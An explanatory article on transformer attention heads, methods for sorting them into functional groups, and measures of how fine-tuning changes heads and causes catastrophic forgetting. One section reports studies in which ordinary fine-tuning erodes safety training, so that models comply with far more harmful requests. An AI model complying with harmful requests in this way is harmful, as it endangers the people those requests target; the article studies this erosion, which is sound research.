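# Functional groups of attention heads and how fine-tuning disrupts them

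## What does an attention head do, and what is catastrophic forgetting?

Almost all of today's large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in a text to another, and many specialise in a recognisable job. After a model's first training, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on material such as instructions, code or medical questions. The model often then gets worse at things it could do before, and a large decline is called catastrophic forgetting. Some researchers try to explain it by finding out which heads fine-tuning changes and whether those changes cause the decline.

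### Inside a transformer layer

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write out the arithmetic in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. In each layer, an attention block computes a result from the vector at one position and the vectors at earlier positions, and adds it to the vector at that position. A feedforward block then computes a result from the updated vector alone and adds that too. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores give the probabilities of the next token.

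Each layer only adds to the vector at a position, and the running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the stream as a communication channel that every layer reads from and writes to, but that does no processing itself. What layer 3 writes is still there for layer 30 unless a layer in between cancels it. This matters for forgetting because if fine-tuning changes what an earlier layer writes, a later head reads something different and can stop doing its job, even though none of its own weights has changed.

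The attention block consists of several heads working in parallel, and their outputs simply add up, which is why it makes sense to study one head at a time. Each head has four weight matrices. Three of them, W_Q, W_K and W_V, turn the residual stream at a position into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value, often 64 or 128 numbers long. To compute its output at a given position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position up to and including its own. Later positions are off limits. It divides each product by √d, where d is the length of the query, and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

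weight on position j = exp(q · k_j / √d) / sum over all readable positions of exp(q · k / √d)

The weights are positive, sum to one, and form one row of the head's attention pattern. The head then uses them to average the value vectors, and the fourth matrix, W_O (the output projection), converts the average back to the full width of the residual stream.

For example, a toy head with d = 4 processes the text "The tower leans". The query at "leans" is (1, 1, 0, 0), and the keys are (3, 1, 0, 0) for "The", (1, 1, 2, 0) for "tower" and (1, −1, 0, 1) for "leans" itself. The dot products are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 = 2 gives 2, 1 and 0, whose exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, with a total of 11.11. Dividing each exponential by the total gives the row of attention weights, 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the values are (10, 0, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0, 0) and (10, 10, 0, 0), their weighted average is (7.55,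 3.35, 0, 0), and W_O turns that into the vector the head adds at "leans".

Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads from is separate from what it copies. W_Q and W_K determine where it reads from, while W_V and W_O determine what it copies. Fine-tuning could therefore change either one and leave the other intact, and a researcher who looks only at attention patterns would miss a change that affects only what the head copies.

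### Ways of training a model further

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the model does badly. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. Full fine-tuning can update every weight in the model this way. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to chosen matrices, which is the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 LoRA addition to it has about 131,000. A single LoRA addition can still alter every head in a layer, because software usually stacks the query matrices of all the layer's heads into one large matrix.

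Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) differ in what the model learns from, and either can be used with full fine-tuning or LoRA. In SFT, the training data supply the answers, and training makes them more probable by minimising the average of −log p(answer | prompt). In RL, the model produces its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

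Sequential fine-tuning means training a model on one task and then on the next, without returning to the earlier data. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (Ung, Sun and colleagues, 2024) points out that, in practice, language models generally go through several rounds of fine-tuning, often by different people. For example, a company may tune a model for safety and release the weights, and someone else may then tune it for their own purpose.

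### What counts as forgetting

Forgetting on a task is the model's score just after learning the task minus its score after learning later tasks. A model that scores 90 on task A, and 70 on the same test after learning tasks B and C, has forgotten 20 points. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, use the same difference with the opposite sign and call it backward transfer, since later training sometimes helps an old task. Others, including Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026) in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, subtract the final score from the model's best score on the task. That figure can never be negative and is often larger, so results from different papers are not always comparable.

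The definition doesn't count the loss of abilities the model had before the first task, which can be most of the damage. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained Llama-2-7B-chat on a sequence of classification tasks. Its average score on those tasks was 86.1 right after learning each one and 83.8 at the end, a forgetting of 2.3 points. (This figure is slightly low because the average includes the last task, which the model had no chance to forget.) On four general tests, with five worked examples in the prompt, the model's average fell from 46.6 to 27.0. On one of them, HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely of four continuations, the score dropped from 59 to 24, about what guessing would yield.

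### Forgotten safety training

Later fine-tuning can undo safety training. Ung and colleagues paired each of three safety or bias tasks with each of three capability tasks, and trained the base version of Llama 2 7B on each pair in both orders. When the model learned BBQ, a set of questions about social bias, and then grade-school science questions, it lost 43.45 points on BBQ. In the opposite order, it lost 1.02 points on science. The gap was often much smaller, and in one pairing BBQ lost 46.85 points and the capability task lost 16.87. But in all nine pairings, the safety or bias task lost more when it was trained first than the capability task did when it was trained first.

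These tests mostly measured question answering rather than refusal of dangerous requests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) later measured refusal in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, which tuned two chat models on three harmless tasks in a row (writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions). Averaged over all six orders, the share of harmful requests that the models complied with rose from 5.8 to 33.5 percent for Llama-3-8B and from 52.1 to 68.7 percent for Mistral-7B. Depending on the order, Llama's final figure ranged from 19.6 to 52.1 percent. They applied LoRA only to the query, key, value and output matrices, so weight changes inside attention heads were enough to produce this increase, though the result does not identify which heads were responsible.

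Forgetting can also happen very fast. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 ordinary instruction examples, and its compliance with harmful requests rose from 6.2 to 75.4 percent. With LoRA, compliance was 2.4 percent after the same 100 examples but reached 44.8 percent after 5,000. Ten safety examples were enough to reverse the effect of full fine-tuning on the 100, which suggests that it had not erased the model's ability to refuse.

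### Gradient interference

Old and new tasks share the same weights, and the standard account of forgetting starts there. Write θ for the weights, L_old for the loss on the old task and g_old for its gradient. When the weights change by a small amount Δ, the old loss changes by about g_old · Δ. One plain gradient step on the new task changes the weights by Δ = −η g_new, where η is the step size (the learning rate). Substituting,

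change in L_old ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

with an error of order η², so that halving the step cuts the error to roughly a quarter. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the dot product is positive and the old task improves too. If the dot product is negative, learning the new task raises the old loss.

Suppose a model has two weights, with g_old = (1, 2), g_new = (3, −2) and η = 0.1. The dot product is 3 − 4 = −1, so the old loss rises by 0.1. The step is (−0.3, +0.2). Moving the first weight lowers the old loss by 0.3, but moving the second raises it by 0.4. The new loss falls by about 1.3, so someone tracking only the new task's score would not see the harm to the old task.

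Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method keeps some old examples and computes g_old from them. Whenever the dot product of g_old and g_new is negative, it replaces g_new with the nearest vector that does not conflict with g_old, which in the example is (3.2, −1.6). To first order, a step using this vector leaves the old loss unchanged and still lowers the new loss by 1.28. A year later, *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) went further and proposed training that increases the dot products between different examples' gradients.

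The account has some support in language models. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) took the test questions whose gradient similarity was negative and ranked them by how negative it was. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the most negative third contained 137 forgotten questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and the least negative third contained 4. The difference was smaller on medical questions, with 113 forgotten in the most negative third and 37 in the least negative.

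The formula covers only one small step, but fine-tuning takes hundreds. Right after a model has learned the old task well, g_old is close to zero, so the first-order term almost vanishes. Ung and colleagues note that the remaining change in the old loss depends on its curvature, or how steeply it rises as the weights move away from the minimum. Two of their three safety tasks ended in markedly sharper minima than the capability tasks, and sharper minima went with more forgetting, though six tasks are a small sample for establishing a trend.

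Real optimisers also use more than the current gradient. Adam, a common one, mixes in a running average of earlier gradients, computed when the weights were different. Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, replayed 13 training runs of small language models update by update and split each update into these two parts. In every run, the earlier gradients, summed over training, pushed probability away from the old task's answers, while the current gradient pushed it back. Using g_old · g_new alone would have predicted the wrong sign. The right quantity is the dot product of g_old with the step the optimiser actually takes.

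Choosing harmless-looking data does not solve the problem either. Guo and colleagues ranked ordinary examples by how closely their gradients matched the gradient from harmful training data, then tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 that matched least. The tuned model still complied with 52.7 percent of harmful requests, compared with 76.2 percent after tuning on 100 random examples. Closer gradient matches increased the damage, but most of it occurred even with the least similar examples.

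### Ablation and activation patching

Gradients concern weights. To learn what a particular head contributes when the model runs, researchers interfere with its output.

Ablation means removing a head's output and measuring what the model can no longer do. The simplest version replaces the output with zeros. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider it slightly more principled to replace it with the head's average output over many texts, because zero has no special meaning inside the network. A head may supply a constant that later layers depend on, and zeroing it breaks them for reasons unrelated to the task. Ablation can also make an important head look unimportant, because some models have backup heads that do little until another head fails and then take over about 70 percent of its work, according to an estimate Heimersheim and Nanda cite.

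Activation patching replaces a component's activity in one run with its activity from another. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter saves the activity from the first run, then repeats the second run with one piece of that activity swapped in. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that piece was sufficient to carry the difference. Copying activity from a failing run into a working one tests whether the piece was necessary, and the two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can produce the answer alone, corrupting one in a working run changes nothing, but restoring one in a failing run brings the answer back.

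The two runs can also come from versions of a model before and after fine-tuning, which makes patching well suited to studying forgetting. Guo and colleagues copied the residual stream after the final layer from a safety-trained model into its fine-tuned descendant and recovered 96.9 percent of the lost margin in favour of refusing. But after the final layer, a model does little more than turn the vector into token scores, so a patch there would carry over almost any difference between the two models. Patching a single head with many layers still to run is a much harder test.

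## How are attention heads sorted into functional groups?

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards, has 1,024 attention heads. Nobody can patch and describe each one for every task, so researchers sort heads into functional groups, sets of heads that do the same job according to a stated test. They can group heads by attention pattern, by score on artificial text, by the effect of interfering with the head, or by running a clustering algorithm on several measurements at once. Different tests often give different groups, so a claim that fine-tuning has damaged a model's "retrieval heads" depends on the test used to group them.

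### By the look of the attention pattern

An attention pattern can be drawn as a square grid, with a row for each token and a column for each token it can attend to. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, found five recurring types of pattern in BERT, an early transformer whose heads can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. In the vertical type, every token attends to the same one or two tokens, which produces a stripe. In the diagonal type, each token attends to its neighbour. A third type mixes stripes and diagonals. The block type appears when the input has two sentences and tokens attend mostly within their own. The heterogeneous type covers all other patterns, and its shape changes with the text.

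They labelled about 400 pictures by hand, trained an image classifier on them, and ran it on up to 1,000 examples from each of seven language tasks. Between 32 and 61 percent of the patterns were heterogeneous, depending on the task. They treated this as an upper limit on the share of heads that might track anything in the language beyond neighbouring words and punctuation-like markers.

The pictures of attention were a poor guide to what heads do. Nearly all the stripes fell on two marker tokens that BERT's input format adds to a text, although Kovaleva and colleagues had expected them to fall on informative words such as nouns and negations. Heads with the same type of pattern also differed in how much they mattered to performance, and the pictures don't show what a head copies.

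Most current language models don't use BERT's markers, and their heads can't attend to later tokens, so the five types don't carry over directly. The diagonal pattern still appears in previous-token heads, and the stripe pattern in heads that put most of their attention weight on the first token of the text.

### By a score on random text

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines induction heads by two properties they show on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and it must make that attended token more probable as the next one (copying). Because the tokens are random, only the repetition can predict what comes next. In ordinary prose, a head might attend to the right word for some other reason.

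For a sequence of n random tokens followed by the same n tokens again, the prefix-matching or induction score is

score = (1/n) × sum over t from n+1 to 2n of a(t, t − n + 1)

where a(t, s) is the attention weight that the token at position t places on position s. Take "fox lamp seven fox lamp seven", where n is 3. At the second "fox", the right target is the first "lamp". At the second "lamp" it is the first "seven", and at the second "seven" it is the second "fox". A head that gives these targets weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 scores 0.7. A perfect induction head scores 1. With 50 tokens and one repeat, a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.014.

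*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports scores for the attention heads in Llama-3-8B on sequences of 50 random tokens repeated four times. About 3 percent of the heads, or roughly 30, scored 0.3 or more, and the highest score was 0.98. The 0.3 cut-off is a convention, and moving it changes the size of the group.

These scores measure only prefix matching, on the argument that many unrelated heads also copy well. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) adds a separate copying score, which is 1 for an ideal induction head. The copying score is useful after fine-tuning because fine-tuning can change a head's output without changing its prefix-matching score.

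An induction head also depends on an earlier layer. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* explains that previous-token heads first store at each position which token came before it, and the induction head then searches that stored information. Fine-tuning can therefore lower the induction score of a head in layer 10 by changing a previous-token head in layer 4.

The group is fairly stable across kinds of input. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) applies the test to SpiritLM, a model that handles both speech and text, using random text tokens, random speech tokens and a mixture of the two. Similar heads scored high in all three cases, though their scores varied.

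But a synthetic test can also mislabel a head. Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, found four heads among the 144 in GPT-2 small that seemed to detect whether the current token had already appeared in the text. When a word was repeated, one of them, head 0 in layer 3, attended to the first occurrence 51 times as strongly as it attended from an ordinary word to a random earlier position. Its false alarms also rose with the number of different tokens in the text, almost exactly as Balogh's theory predicted (R² = 0.99).

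But the texts with more distinct tokens were also longer. When Balogh fixed the length at 200 tokens and varied only the number of distinct tokens, the head gave a false alarm for every new token, even when the text contained just five distinct tokens. The head attended to earlier text whether or not anything had repeated. Balogh relabelled it a prefix-attention head and kept the original label for the other three.

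### By causal role

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, grouped heads by what they contribute to a task. They tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which the model should continue with "Mary". The model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time, and the average gap between the two scores was 3.56.

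To find the heads responsible, they developed path patching, a form of activation patching. It replaces a head's output only along particular routes to later components, using activity from a matching sentence with three unrelated names. If the gap between the two scores shrinks, that route was carrying information needed for the task.

They worked backwards from the output. Three heads in the last layers contributed strongly to the right name, and two pushed against it. The three helpful heads attended mainly to "Mary", so the next step was to find out which earlier heads affected their queries. Four did, by steering attention away from "John". Those four in turn relied on heads that notice that "John" occurs twice and pass on where it first appeared. The search ended with 26 heads in seven classes:

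| Class | Heads | Job in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are removed |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Duplicate token, induction and previous token (three classes) | 9 in all | Detect that "John" has occurred before, and where |

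Further tests supported the labels. For example, Wang and colleagues passed each name through the value and output matrices of each name mover, as if the head attended only to that name. That name was among the five highest-scoring output tokens over 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

With the other heads replaced by their averages, the 26 heads preserved 87 percent of the score gap. But the list is probably incomplete. Wang and colleagues looked for sets of heads whose removal would affect the 26-head circuit and the whole model very differently, and found sets for which the two results differed by up to 3.09, almost the size of the original gap. Something outside the circuit was making up for the loss. These sets usually included heads from more than one of the seven classes.

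*HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this the canonical worked example of finding circuits at the level of heads. The example is so well known that a language model that sorts these 26 heads correctly may be remembering the answer, which makes it a doubtful test for automated methods. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer from GPT-5 that lists the main classes and names individual heads, referring to published work.

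Path patching takes a lot of work for one narrow task. In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to cover reasoning more broadly, with eight functions: retrieval from the prompt, recall of knowledge, understanding of meaning, understanding of grammar, calculation, logical reasoning, inference and decision-making. They used GPT-4o to break reasoning questions into steps and label each step with one of these functions. After human checks, 570 questions with 3,402 labelled steps remained.

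For each step, they recorded every head's output at the five most important tokens of the model's answer. They trained a small classifier to predict the step's function from these outputs. A head's importance for a function is its output multiplied by how fast the classifier's score for that function rises as the output increases. They ranked the heads by importance and kept those before the point where the importance curve flattens. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this gave 59 heads for calculation and 139 for inference.

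So far the method is only correlational, since a head's output may reveal that a question involves arithmetic even if the head does nothing to help answer it. Ma and colleagues therefore masked each group by shrinking its heads' outputs to a thousandth of their size, and compared the results with those from masking the same number of random heads. They counted an answer as unaffected if it stayed similar enough to the model's original answer, so their "accuracy" measures how little the answers changed, whether or not they were right.

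In the Llama model, masking random heads left 84.7 percent of retrieval answers unaffected, while masking retrieval heads left only 8.2 percent unaffected. The difference was much smaller for calculation, at 83.1 percent with random heads masked and 66.2 percent with calculation heads masked. For decision-making, the share fell from 90.9 to 4.6 percent, but the published percentages for that function are multiples of 1/22, which suggests that only 22 answers were tested. In the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, masking calculation heads did less harm than masking random ones, leaving 80.1 percent of answers unaffected compared with 69.7 percent.

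Masking one group and testing another function shows how separate the groups are. These are the percentages of answers that survived:

| Heads masked | Llama-3.1-8B, retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B, recall | Qwen3-8B, retrieval | Qwen3-8B, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.7 | 83.8 | 75.3 | 53.5 |
| Retrieval | 8.2 | 33.3 | 38.2 | 57.6 |
| Recall | 75.3 | 38.4 | 71.2 | 30.3 |

In Qwen3-8B, each group mattered mainly for its own function. In the Llama model, masking the retrieval heads disturbed recall slightly more than masking the recall heads did, although masking the recall heads did more damage on a second measure, of text similarity. The name "retrieval heads" may therefore be too narrow, at least in Llama.

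In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) approximated each head's output, over many prompts, as a mixture of the directions that represent particular tokens in the model's final matrix. In Mistral-7B, one head's output mostly followed the directions for months and another's those for nationalities. To find the heads for countries, they ranked all heads by how much of the variation in their output could be explained by country names. They then tested the top heads by reversing the sign of their outputs. Reversing eight heads, 0.8 percent of the total, made the model noticeably worse at trivia questions whose answer was a country, and less so at other questions. Reversing random heads spread over the layers in the same way had no significant effect. This control is stricter than picking random heads from anywhere in the model, because some layers matter more than others.

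### By clustering

All these methods start with an idea of what to look for. A clustering algorithm instead takes a list of measurements for each head and puts similar heads together, and the researcher names the groups afterwards. Suppose six heads have the following scores:

| Head | Previous-token attention | Induction | First-token attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
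| C | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| D | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| F | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

One common algorithm, k-means, needs the number of clusters in advance. With three clusters, it might start with A, C and E as the centres and assign every other head to the nearest one. B joins A, and D joins C. F, a mixed head, is √(0.6² + 0.4² + 0.1²) = 0.73 from A, √(0.2² + 0.4² + 0.1²) = 0.46 from C and 0.70 from E, so it joins C.

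The algorithm then moves each centre to the average of its cluster. The new centres are (0.85, 0.05, 0.10) for A and B, (0.13, 0.63, 0.17) for C, D and F, and E's own scores for E. F is now 0.66, 0.29 and 0.70 away from them, so it stays in the second cluster. No other head changes cluster either, so the algorithm stops. Someone who labels the second cluster "induction heads" therefore includes F, whose induction score is half of C's and only slightly higher than its own previous-token attention score.

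Researchers often use the silhouette to judge a clustering when they don't know the right answer. For each head, a is the average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The silhouette is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. It is close to 1 for a head deep inside a compact cluster and close to 0 for one on the border between clusters. A head alone in its cluster gets 0 by convention. Head F has a = 0.44 and b = 0.66, so its silhouette is 0.33. Head A has a silhouette of 0.86.

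Changing the number of clusters or the measurements changes the result. The best k-means grouping in each case is:

| Measurements | Clusters | Groups | Average silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2 | A B / C D E F | 0.52 |
| All three | 3 | A B / C D F / E | 0.56 |
| All three | 4 | A B / C D / E / F | 0.46 |
| Without first-token attention | 3 | A B / C D / E F | 0.62 |

With two clusters, E is grouped with the induction heads, although its induction score is 0.1. With four, F forms its own cluster. Leaving out first-token attention puts F in the same cluster as E, because it removes E's one distinctive feature and both heads then appear to do little. This grouping has the highest silhouette score. A high score means that the clusters are compact in the chosen measurements, but it doesn't show whether those measurements were the right ones.

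Real heads can be much harder to separate than these six. *Pruning as a Lens* (2026) clustered the heads of two vision transformers, which process images, by where their attention peaked on tens of thousands of pictures. The silhouette was between 0.07 and 0.14 for every number of clusters from 2 to 10, and no number stood out. Heads from the last two or three layers tended to separate from the rest, but the paper interprets the clusters as tendencies rather than sharp groups. Clusters can also be very uneven in size. In *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), k-means with three clusters put seven heads of the protein model ESM-3 in one cluster and about a hundred in another.

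Some methods don't force a head like F into a group. *DeAR* (2026), which uses head groups to guide the adaptation of a vision-language model, puts mixed heads in their own class. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN finds clusters as dense regions and doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the attention patterns of StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, as the models completed Java programs.

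Katzy and colleagues trained a neural network to reconstruct partly hidden pictures of attention patterns, which forced it to summarise each picture in 512 numbers. They reduced these to eight and ran HDBSCAN separately on each head, with about 110,000 patterns per head. This sorts patterns much as was done for BERT, but without hand labels. It recovered familiar diagonals and stripes, as well as nested squares that the researchers had not seen described before. The squares disappeared when they fed random tokens to the model under study, so these patterns depended on the structure of the code.

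### Do the groups recur across models?

If a group reflects something real about how transformers work, similar groups should appear in models that different companies trained separately. *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs* (2026) tests this by clustering tasks instead of heads. It measures how far each head's activity on a task departs from that head's average over 22 tasks, then groups tasks with similar profiles. The same five groups of tasks recurred in nine models, with silhouette scores between 0.48 and 0.60, though a simple split into formal tasks and the rest scored higher. An easy and a hard set of science questions were always grouped together, while a set of common-sense questions was grouped with different tasks in different models. The result concerns which tasks use similar heads within a model, and doesn't show that the models have matching sets of heads.

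Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked directly for head roles in four models from three families. They found heads that mark where one segment of a logic problem ends, heads that move information within a segment, and heads that look up whether a statement is true. They also cite earlier findings that the heads filling a role can change during training while the overall procedure stays the same. This complicates the study of forgetting, because if fine-tuning moves a role from one head to another, a researcher who tracks only the first head will see what looks like severe damage even though the skill is intact.

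Groups that recur are not necessarily important either. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) had people and language models complete abstract patterns such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. They measured how similar each head's outputs were across eight patterns, and scored the head by how closely those similarities matched the similarities between people's brain responses, recorded from the front of the scalp. They then clustered the 20 highest-scoring heads in Llama-3.1-70B by how they distributed attention over the seven visible symbols.

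The heads formed three clusters. The nine heads in one attended mainly to the symbol that occurred only once, and the seven in another attended mainly to symbols that repeated. Pinier and colleagues named these profiles novelty and repetition. The third cluster, of four heads, resembled both. The researchers repeated the clustering separately in each of 17 models and compared the three largest clusters with the original profiles. A novelty-like cluster (a correlation of at least 0.5) appeared in all 17 models and a repetition-like one in 13. Finding a novelty-like cluster in every model is less impressive than it sounds, because almost 47 percent of all heads in these models had a novelty-like profile by the same cut-off.

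Task accuracy depended mostly on heads other than the most repetition-like or novelty-like ones. When Pinier and colleagues removed heads in order of their causal effect on the answer, starting with the function-vector heads that patching identifies, accuracy fell by up to 42.6 percentage points more than with random removal. Removing the most repetition-like heads first lowered accuracy by at most 11.2 points more than random removal. Removing the most novelty-like heads first was never more than 0.3 points worse than random removal, and usually lowered accuracy less. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 800 novelty-like heads out of 5,120 lowered accuracy from 71.5 to 63.5 percent, while removing 800 random heads typically brought it below 50 percent.

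A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that novelty heads matter more than the main comparison indicates. When Pinier and colleagues removed 130 repetition heads from Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy fell by 5.5 points. As a control, they removed 130 novelty heads from roughly the same layers, and accuracy fell by 15 points. The most novelty-like heads may therefore seem harmless partly because of the layers they are in. Pinier and colleagues acknowledge that the random heads in the main comparison did not come from matching layers. The much larger effect of the function-vector heads is harder to explain by layer. Across all 17 models, a head's similarity to brain activity had almost no correlation with its causal effect on the answer (0.017 on average).

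### Do the methods agree, and can one head do several jobs?

Different methods sometimes find the same heads under different names. In GPT-2 small, the three heads that kept Balogh's label after the length test ranked first, second and fourth on a test for duplicate token heads, one of Wang and colleagues' seven classes. Balogh's new finding was that these heads respond to repeated words of many kinds, not only names. Balogh also used standard tests to count 11 previous-token heads and 16 induction heads in the same model, and the three groups did not overlap.

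Two methods can identify the same head but assign it different functions. The induction heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit showed both prefix matching and copying in the usual test on repeated random tokens. In the sentences about Mary and John, however, the model used their output to signal where "John" had first appeared, not to copy the next word. A high induction score shows what a head can do on repeated random tokens, but its contribution to another task has to be tested separately.

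Ablation shows that the same head can matter in several situations. Balogh removed the four original candidates together and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Replacing their outputs with averages raised perplexity by 9.3 percent on sentences with repeated words and by 13.0 percent on sentences without any, so heads that specialise in detecting repetition were evidently doing something else as well. Replacing the outputs with zeros suggested instead that the heads mattered only for repetition, since perplexity rose by 14.3 percent on sentences with repeated words and barely changed on the rest. Balogh trusts the averages more, following Wang and colleagues, who found that zeroing gave noisy results.

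In Katzy and colleagues' clustering, most heads in the smallest StarCoder2 model produced only a few kinds of pattern, but some heads in the larger models, especially in the later layers of the 7-billion-parameter one, produced many. The pattern such a head produces on one text is therefore weak evidence of how it usually behaves.

A study's design partly determines whether it can detect that a head has several roles. Ma and colleagues gave every reasoning step a single label and acknowledge that they assumed one function per head, although a head may serve several. In *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, a follow-up on models that handle images and text, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each head and function, so a head could qualify for more than one function. A head's importance for one function was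 only weakly correlated with its importance for others, which suggests that the groups are partly separate, but some heads supported several functions. Fine-tuning that changes such a head can affect more than one skill, even if a study assigned the head only one function.

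## How can one tell that fine-tuning has disrupted a head?

Fine-tuning can change a head's weights, its attention pattern, its output or its causal role (how much the model's performance depends on it). A study that reports disruption may have measured only one of these, and one can change a lot while another stays the same. The measures below all compare the same head before and after fine-tuning, and all except the first require running both versions of the model on the same texts.

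### Distance between weights

If fine-tuning turns a weight matrix W into W′, then

relative change = ‖W′ − W‖ / ‖W‖

where ‖W‖, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is cheap to compute, but a large value doesn't prove that the head works differently. Attention weights depend on queries and keys only through their dot products. Doubling W_Q and halving W_K therefore leaves every attention weight as it was, although the two matrices have changed by 100 and 50 percent.

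The same holds for any invertible matrix A. Multiplying W_Q by A and W_K by the inverse of A's transpose preserves every query-key dot product, as *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) explains. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) gives the matching rule for W_V and W_O, in which the change to W_O cancels the change to W_V.

Many current models have less of this freedom. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) rotates each query and key by angles that depend on its position, and only transformations compatible with those rotations preserve the scores. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one key matrix, so their keys can't be rescaled separately. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) calculates that RoPE and grouped-query attention together cut the free numbers in a layer's queries and keys from H × D² to G × D, for H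 heads of width D in G groups. With 32 heads of width 128 in 8 groups, that is a drop from 524,288 to 1,024. Simple scaling is still possible, and RoPE doesn't restrict the value and output matrices, according to *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026).

Changes to W_Q and W_K can cancel each other and leave a head's computation unchanged, as can changes to W_V and W_O. Nothing pushes fine-tuning towards changes that cancel exactly, but part of any weight change can be harmless in this way, so comparing the individual matrices can overstate the disruption. Comparing the products W_QᵀW_K and W_OW_V avoids this problem because the harmless changes cancel inside them. Neither comparison detects disruption in a head whose weights stayed the same but whose inputs changed because earlier layers did.

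### Changes in the attention pattern

Let a be one row of a head's attention pattern before fine-tuning, and a′ the same row afterwards. Three common measures are

KL divergence = sum over j of a_j × log₂(a_j / a′_j)

cosine similarity = (a · a′) / (‖a‖ ‖a′‖)

entropy change = H(a′) − H(a), where H(a) = −sum over j of a_j × log₂ a_j

KL divergence is zero when the rows are identical and has no upper limit. Cosine similarity is 1 when the rows are identical and 0 when no token gets weight in both. Entropy is zero when all the weight is on one token and reaches its maximum, log₂ n bits, when a head spreads its attention evenly over n tokens. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) averages the KL divergence over all the rows of a pattern and then over many texts. Kovaleva and colleagues turned each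 whole pattern into one list of numbers and took the cosine similarity of the two lists.

Suppose a head attends to four tokens with weights (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), an entropy of 1.36 bits. Fine-tuning could change the row in several ways:

| New row | Entropy change (bits) | KL divergence (bits) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | +0.64 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Redirected: (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) | 0 | 1.68 | 0.31 |
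| Sharpened: (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | −1.11 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

The redirected head now attends mainly to a different token, but its entropy is exactly the same because entropy depends on the sizes of the weights, not on which tokens receive them. KL divergence does detect this change, but it is nearly the same for the uniform head, which has lost its focus, and the sharpened head, which attends more strongly to its old target. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) therefore adds a rank correlation, which shows whether the tokens keep their order from most to least attended. If KL divergence is high but the order is unchanged, the head has only redistributed its weight among the tokens. If the order has also changed, the head has new targets.

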